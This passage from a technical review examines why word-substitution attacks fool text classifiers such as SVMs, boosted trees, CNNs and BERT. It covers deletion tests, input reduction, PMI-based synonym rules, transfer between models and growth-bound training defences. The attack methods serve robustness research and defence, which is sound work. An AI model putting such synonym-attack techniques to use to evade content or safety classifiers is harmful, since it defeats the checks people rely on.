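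The comparison between classifiers is more convincing. One of the five, Sec-SVM, is a linear SVM that limits the size of every weight so that no single feature can change the score much. An attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it, more than for the other classifiers. However, it detected slightly less malware in unaltered apps.

In one malicious app, the ten strongest features for the RBF SVM each accounted for between 3.5% and 10.4% of the evidence. For Sec-SVM the range was 3.4% to 3.5%, and fooling it took 31 added features. In another app, the evidence was spread about as evenly for both classifiers (evenness scores of 0.61 and 0.63), and fooling them took similar numbers of added features (31 and 39).

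These results support the general claim that spreading a linear classifier's weight across more features makes an attack that can change only a few of them less effective. But a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the weight is concentrated, because a low starting score also makes an attack easy. The results also provide no direct evidence about trees or convolutional networks, which were not among the five classifiers.

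### Deletion, keep-only tests and input reduction

Calculating F(k) requires a contribution for every word, which only a linear classifier provides exactly. Two simpler tests work for all three model families. A deletion test removes the k most important words and measures how far the score falls, while a keep-only test keeps only those words and measures how much of the score remains.

A deletion test shows whether the classifier needs the words to reach its label, and a keep-only test shows whether the words are enough on their own. If a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "brilliant", any one of these words might be enough for a favourable label, so deleting just one may not change the label.

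Repetition causes a similar problem because max pooling may hide the loss of one "mortgage" if the complaint contains another. The test should therefore delete every occurrence of a word at once.

Neither test is reliable if the experimenter looks only at the label. Keeping only the three strongest words of the balanced complaint gives a score of 0.3, higher than the 0.2 for the whole text, because this discards all the opposing evidence. Deleting the same three words changes the label. Any other three supporting words would have done the same, so neither result shows that the classifier relied on those three in particular. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the strongest words with randomly chosen supporting words in the keep-only test too.

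Input reduction is the most extreme form of the keep-only test. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text until a neural network changed its prediction. In all three tasks studied, this often reduced a sentence to a single word. The network's confidence in its original prediction fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose, although people could not make sense of what was left.

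Input reduction can leave a single word even when the network's decision did not depend on any particular word, as the balanced complaint shows. The method would first remove the 29 opposing words, which raises the score from 0.2 to 3.1. It would then remove supporting words one at a time until one was left, with a score of 0.1 and the label still "loan". With the sigmoid function, the probability of "loan" would be 55% at the start and 52% at the end, so the one remaining word would keep nearly all of the original confidence.

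*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), which used input reduction to study the errors of sentiment classifiers, notes that the method requires meaningful confidence values for unseen input. A single word is unlike almost anything in the training texts, so a network may assign it high confidence because of factors that had little effect on its prediction for the full sentence.

Yuan and colleagues used a deletion test to explain why texts altered to fool other networks seldom fooled BERT-type ones. They replaced each word in a story about HP in turn with an unknown symbol and recorded the fall in the log likelihood of the correct label. For most of the networks, replacing "Storage", "servers" or "HP" caused the largest falls, while for the BERT-type networks the falls were spread over more words. The researchers argue that this makes BERT-type networks harder to fool by changing a few words.

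The evidence for this is thin, since the published illustration covers only one story and all the classifiers were neural networks. The log-likelihood scale also complicates the comparison. When a network's score for the correct label falls from 1 to −1, the log likelihood falls by 1.0, but when the score falls from 8 to 6, it falls by only 0.002, because the probability stays close to 100%. A very confident network can therefore appear to depend on no word, even if one word supplies much of its score. Measuring the change in the score before the network converts it into a probability would avoid this problem.

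### Reading the complaint curves

The accuracy curves for the complaints combine the two causes that the invented examples separate. A complaint is no longer classified correctly once the changes have moved its score by more than its original lead over the other labels. This can happen early because the lead was small or because the attack removed a very influential word.

The trees' accuracy stopped falling once the single-word search had changed 20% of the words. This could mean that the trees rely on a few words, all of which had been replaced by then. It could also mean that the search failed to find other words that matter. Words that no tree tests all get the same single-word score, so their order is arbitrary, and words that matter only in combination may rank no higher than these.

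The trees' accuracy also fell below the plateau when BERT chose the replacements for the same 30% of words. The further drop must have come from the choice of new words. The plateau is therefore consistent with the trees relying on a few words, but it does not establish that they do.

The SVM's accuracy kept falling as the attack grew to 30% of the words, which is hard to reconcile with reliance on only a few words. This decline is expected of a weighted sum whose evidence is spread across many words, because each supporting word the attack removes lowers the score a little more. For instance, the complaint with 35 supporting and 25 opposing words would still be classified correctly after an attack on 10% of its words, but would be misclassified before the attack reached 20%.

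The SVM's accuracy could also have fallen more gradually because the search ranked words by weight alone and so reached some influential ones late. In that case, the SVM would rely more heavily on a few words than its curve suggests.

The CNN shows some of both patterns. Its accuracy falls sharply at first and less later, but part of the total fall reflects its sensitivity to any change in wording.

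A modest attack can also fail to reveal strong reliance on a few words. If the attack replaces the strongest word in the concentrated complaint, which adds 2.0 to the score, with a synonym that adds 1.8, the score falls only from 2.02 to 1.82. The classifier would appear robust in a test of accuracy, although nearly all of its score still comes from one word.

An experimenter could tell which cause was more important from records for individual complaints, but not from average accuracy. For each complaint, they would need to know how far the correct label originally led, how many words were deleted before the label changed, and how much of the supporting evidence came from the strongest words. All three classifiers lost between 8 and 10 points of accuracy when the attack changed the first 5% of words. That loss reflects close decisions if most of the newly misclassified complaints began with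 a small lead, and reliance on a few words if most began with a large one.

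## Whether the weakness comes from the data or the classifier

An altered text that fools a linear classifier sometimes also fools a CNN, but more often does not. One possible explanation for this partial transfer is that the training texts contain patterns that predict the label but disappear when someone rewords the text. If so, every classifier trained on those texts can learn the same patterns, and attacks should often transfer. An attacker could even choose replacements by counting words, without using a classifier.

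The other explanation is that the weakness comes from the particular classifier, through its tokenisation, text representation, learning algorithm or training settings. If so, changing these while keeping the same texts should change robustness, and texts altered to fool one classifier should often fail to fool another.

### Words that match a label by accident

Suppose that half of all reviews are favourable and that a word unrelated to the writer's opinion occurs in five reviews. The chance that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. A collection with 10,000 such words would contain about 625 that seem to predict the label perfectly.

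Kuleshov and colleagues argue that adversarial examples in text are caused by coincidences in how often words appear with each label. In their example, "definitely" occurs more often in favourable reviews, while "certainly" is evenly divided between favourable and unfavourable ones. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" in an unfavourable review pushes the score towards the wrong label without changing the meaning.

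Their theory calls a word uninformative if it is equally probable under both labels. It calls the word spurious if, in the training texts, the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels exceeds a threshold γ. With V uninformative words, each making up at most a share p of all words, the expected number of spurious words is at least

V × [1 − Φ(γ/σ)], where σ² = (1/D) × (1/p − 1)

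Here D is the total number of words in the training texts, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

If a million words of training text include 10,000 uninformative words that each occur about ten times, σ is 0.32, and the formula guarantees that about 140 of them look at least twice as frequent under the label the attacker wants. This bound is very conservative because the proof uses only a quarter of the actual variance; with the full variance, the estimate is nearly 1,400. If the collection grew to 100 million words, each of these words would occur about 1,000 times and almost none would look twice as frequent under that label, although the extra text would also bring in new rare words.

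A second result estimates when synonyms are enough to change a label. Suppose a review contains 90 uninformative words, the correct label leads by 5 on the naive Bayes scale, and the attacker may replace ten words, so each replacement must shift the score by 0.5. With the same σ, the formula gives a 13% chance that a single synonym does this and a 51% chance that at least one of five does. If every word has five synonyms, about 46 of the 90 would have a suitable substitute, far more than the ten the attacker needs. This estimate is rough because the formula treats the five synonyms as independent even though they all replace the same word.

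The theory also assumes that the classifier has learned the coincidences, so that adding a spurious word raises its score by at least γ. Naive Bayes satisfies this assumption because its weight for a word is the log ratio itself. Kuleshov and colleagues extend the assumption to other linear models and to neural networks. However, boosted trees, support vector machines and convolutional networks probably satisfy it to different degrees.

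The same coincidence in the training data can create a weakness in one classifier and not in another. A linear SVM's weights don't depend on training texts that are easy to classify, so if all five reviews containing a word are easy, the word's weight is exactly zero. Boosted trees are even less likely to use such a word. In the earlier XGBoost example, a word in 200 texts had a gain of about 31, while a word in five texts would have a gain of about 0.5. A CNN that keeps its pretrained embeddings fixed receives similar numbers for "definitely" and "certainly", so it can't easily treat them very differently. A CNN that adjusts its embeddings can learn the coincidence more easily.

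Some associations between words and labels reflect real usage. Kuleshov and colleagues mention "awfully", which can strengthen either praise or criticism. Singh and colleagues give a clearer example in their 2020 work on product reviews. One reviewer complained that it was difficult to find a station "with good reception", and changing "good" to "fantastic" lowered a CNN's probability of a negative review from 56% to 33%. "Fantastic" is more common in favourable reviews, so more training text would not remove that association.

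### Attacks built from word counts

If the data explanation is right, an attacker should be able to fool a classifier with word counts alone. Yuan and colleagues tested this using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label z occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, z) = log [P(w, z) / (P(w) × P(z))]

Their rules replace a word with a synonym that has a lower PMI with the correct label and a higher PMI with the other labels. The attack applies the rules with the largest combined PMI change first and stops once it has changed 30% of the words.

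They also derived rules from six neural networks. For every training text and every permitted synonym, they measured how much the replacement lowered the networks' score for the correct label and raised the others, then averaged the results for each word pair. Once the rules exist, an attacker can apply either kind without querying the target. PWWS, the direct attack in the table, sent about 175 queries per news story and 97 per film-review sentence.

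| Target | Texts | Rules from PMI | Rules from six networks | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | AG News | 39.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| CNN | Film-review sentences | 84.3% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| BERT | AG News | 19.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| BERT | Film-review sentences | 45.1% | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Synonym substitutions chosen using only word counts fooled the CNN on about 40% of news stories and 84% of film-review sentences. The comparison has no control with equally many random synonyms, so some of this success may come from the CNN's sensitivity to any change in wording. But random synonyms did much less damage to CNNs in experiments by Mozes and colleagues, so the word counts probably account for a large part of the success.

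The film-review collection has about a tenth as many texts as the news collection. Under the theory of accidental correlations, a smaller collection should contain more coincidences, which fits the greater success of the PMI rules on film reviews. But the film-review sentences are also shorter and easier to attack by any method, so the size of the collection may not be the reason.

On news, the rules from the six networks fooled the CNN 35 percentage points more often than the PMI rules did. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' scores, which reflect both the characteristics of neural networks and the context of each replacement. This part of the weakness cannot be specific to one network, because the network rules also fooled the study's 63 networks on an average of 69.0% of news texts, compared with 39.6% for the PMI rules.

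The gap also does not prove that the additional weakness comes from the networks rather than the data, because PMI is a crude summary of the training texts. A word that occurs once, in a favourable review, has the same PMI as a word that occurs 200 times, always in favourable reviews. PMI rules therefore give high priority to coincidences that a trained classifier may have ignored. A statistic that accounted for how often each word occurs or which words surround it might close some of the gap without a network.

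Some of the published rules appear to reflect chance associations in the training texts, and others real differences in usage. One rule replaces "flaws" with "flaw" in favourable reviews, because the training texts linked the plural to praise and the singular mainly to criticism. This pattern has no obvious cause other than chance. Another rule replaces "excruciating" with "harrowing" in unfavourable reviews. Critics call powerful dramas harrowing, so that association would probably recur in a new collection of reviews.

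BERT's results suggest that the weakness comes from the classifier. The PMI rules contain no information about any network, but they fooled the CNN about twice as often as they fooled BERT, and both models were trained on the same labelled texts. However, BERT was also pretrained on a lot of unlabelled text, so the comparison does not hold all the data fixed.

### Real patterns and quirks of one network

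Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a different argument for the data explanation. They suggest that classifiers fail because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label, and not on accidents of the training sample. A feature in their sense is any function f that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if

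average of y × f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test helps with ordinary inputs and gives the attacker something to exploit.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the weakness comes from the data, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the researchers chose the wrong classes at random. It labelled 43.7% correctly when every class had a fixed wrong partner, so that the visible content consistently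 pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

If the weakness comes from the data, two classifiers trained on separate samples could learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. All five were neural networks for images, so the result does not show whether SVMs or boosted trees share such patterns with a CNN on text.

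*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) accept that the patterns exist but show that some attacks do not use them. They designed alterations that fool one network but not copies trained from other random starting values. A new network trained on the altered, relabelled images learned almost nothing about real ones. Its accuracy was only 11.3% with random wrong classes and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks.

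They call such weaknesses adversarial bugs and measure them by how much an alteration changes the average prediction of four other copies of the network. With changes to each pixel of 3 on a scale of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks moved that average by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes. With changes of 8, only 0.2% did. Weak attacks therefore often exploited a flaw specific to one network, while stronger ones nearly always changed something that all the copies used.

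If text classifiers behave in the same way, an attack that stops at the first wrong label should rely more on quirks of the classifier it was built to fool, and a heavier attack should transfer better. In the authorship experiment by Haroon and colleagues, most passages altered to fool a random forest failed against the same kind of forest retrained with different random choices, which suggests that even a fairly heavy attack can depend on such quirks.

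### Changing the training and keeping the texts

Training methods can remove most of a CNN's measured weakness without changing the labelled texts. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, add a penalty based on a growth-bound matrix M. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input number j. If a replacement changes the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

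Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For a CNN, the outputs are the values that max pooling retains, and the limits come from the filter weights. Training minimises the ordinary error plus the sum of these limits, and a setting controls the balance between the two. Halving every limit would halve the largest change a given synonym could cause. In the CNN trained on IMDb reviews, the penalty reduced the sum from 10,475 to 4,010.

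The table gives the CNN's accuracy on unaltered texts and under three attacks: PWWS, a genetic search, and PSO, another evolutionary method.

| Texts | Training | Unaltered | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | Standard | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| IMDb reviews | Growth-bound | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo questions | Standard | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
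| Yahoo questions | Growth-bound | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly, so the network did not have to lose useful information to become more robust. Four rival training methods also left the IMDb CNN with 62% to 76% accuracy under PWWS, although all four reduced its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The coincidences in the training texts were the same throughout, so they cannot be enough on their own to make a CNN collapse under attack.

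The data still play a part. Training texts may happen to link "flaw" and "flaws" to opposite labels. If the two words have similar embeddings, a network with strict limits on how fast its output can change with its input can't give them very different scores, so it can make little use of that chance link.

The choice of substitutes may also favour the method. Bouri and Saoud define a word's synonyms as at most eight close neighbours in the GloVe embedding. If the attacks stayed within that set, they made only the small input changes that the penalty guards against. A true synonym with a distant embedding could do more harm. The method also needs slopes, so it has no direct equivalent for boosted trees.

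Other changes in training also support the classifier explanation. Kuleshov and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise sections of mouse genes, then retrained it with small adversarial shifts in its embeddings. Accuracy on unaltered sequences stayed at about 95%, while accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%. In the digit experiment of Kantchelian and colleagues, the choice between an L1 and an L2 penalty changed the robustness of linear classifiers. The same kinds of changes to fraudulent messages affected a random forest and XGBoost very differently, although both used the same tf-idf features.

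Training can also reduce one kind of weakness without reducing another. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after a slight shift. For pixel changes of 3, the share of successful attacks that barely affected the other copies fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the shared patterns did not become harder to manipulate. Manipulating them still took an average change of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for networks trained on adversarial examples.

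### Why shared data do not guarantee transfer

Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on images that uses only the data and no classifier, much like the PMI rules for text. They calculated the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7, then moved every test image a fixed distance towards the average of the other digit. People could still easily recognise the digits. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a CNN.

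The same change harmed all four models, as the data explanation predicts, but it harmed the CNN much less than the others. Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a change transfers if a classifier's internal representation roughly preserves the direction between the two class averages. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met this condition, and the CNN did not. So the effect of a weakness in the data depends on how the classifier represents that data.

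They also describe cases in which transfer fails even though every weakness comes from the data. If two models learn from separate halves of the input features, there is no reason to expect an attack on one to affect the other. Transfer also failed on their marked digits, described earlier, although the linear and quadratic classifiers used the same inputs. Fooling both required combining two separate alterations, even though both had learned patterns that predicted the label.

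In a text version, loan complaints might contain both or neither of two words, while card complaints contain exactly one. A linear SVM trained on counts of single words cannot use this pattern. A decision tree can represent it by checking one word and then the other, although XGBoost might not find it, because splitting on either word alone has no gain. Low transfer between an SVM and boosted trees could therefore mean that they learned different patterns from the same texts, rather than that either learned quirks.

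*UNMASK* (2026), a study of misleading patterns in text classifiers, makes the same distinction. It defines such a pattern as an attribute that changes the probability of a label in the training data, and notes that a trained model may rely on only some of these patterns. Candidate patterns can be found by counting words, but finding out which ones a classifier uses requires testing the classifier itself.

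*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a theory that also combines the two explanations. It starts from the idea that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If the direction for "about a loan" overlaps slightly with the direction for "formal wording", a more formal synonym also shifts the evidence for "loan". According to this account, correlations in the data influence which features overlap, and the overlaps determine which changes cause the network to make errors. Two networks with similar arrangements of features would be vulnerable to the same changes.

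*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the theory that adversarial weakness can come from overlap between the features a network represents. It confirmed the theory's predictions in toy models with controlled overlap, and also reports experiments on the image network ResNet18. The paper describes overlap as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial weakness. The theory could apply to a text CNN, whose embeddings squeeze a large vocabulary into a few hundred numbers. It explains little about a linear SVM on tf-idf vectors, where every word has its own entry and weight.

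Experiments on images suggest that whether the data or the classifier matters more depends on the attack and the training method. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer between detectors depended more on shared network design under one attack and more on shared pretraining and training data under another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks on networks trained to resist adversarial examples transferred better than attacks on ordinary networks, which tended to focus on small regions of an image. Attacks often transferred well between closely related designs even with ordinary training.

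### Tests that could separate the explanations

For two classifiers that are able to learn the same patterns, the possible causes lead to different predictions:

| Test | Accidental word-label matches | Real but fragile patterns | Quirks of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained on the same texts | Attack transfers | Attack transfers | Attack rarely transfers |
| Target trained on a new sample | Attack rarely transfers | Attack transfers | Attack rarely transfers |
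| Replacements chosen by word counts | Attack works | Attack works | Attack rarely works |
| Much more text containing the same words | Weakness shrinks | Weakness remains | No clear prediction |

Training the target on a new sample is the most useful test for separating accidents from real patterns. A word that happened to occur five times in one sample, always in favourable reviews, has only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so again if it occurs five times in another. Papernot and colleagues found high transfer between logistic regressions trained on different samples of handwritten digits, which is evidence for real patterns in that data. An equivalent test on text would need to compare transfer between models trained on the same sample with transfer between models trained on different samples, for each of the three families.

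An experimenter could also create chance correlations between words and labels. If they inserted each of 1,000 invented words into five randomly chosen training texts, about 62 would occur under only one of two equally common labels. Adding those words to test texts would show how strongly the SVM, the boosted trees and the CNN had learned each correlation. Because the words have no meaning, any consistent shift towards the label they happened to accompany would have to come from the chance correlation.

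PMI rules offer another test, since they would give all three classifiers the same altered texts without favouring any of them. If the rules fooled all three on mostly the same texts, and the same number of random synonyms did not, that would be evidence for the data explanation. If the rules fooled the CNN but not a CNN with growth-bound training, the pattern would still come from the data, but whether an attacker could exploit it would depend on the training method.
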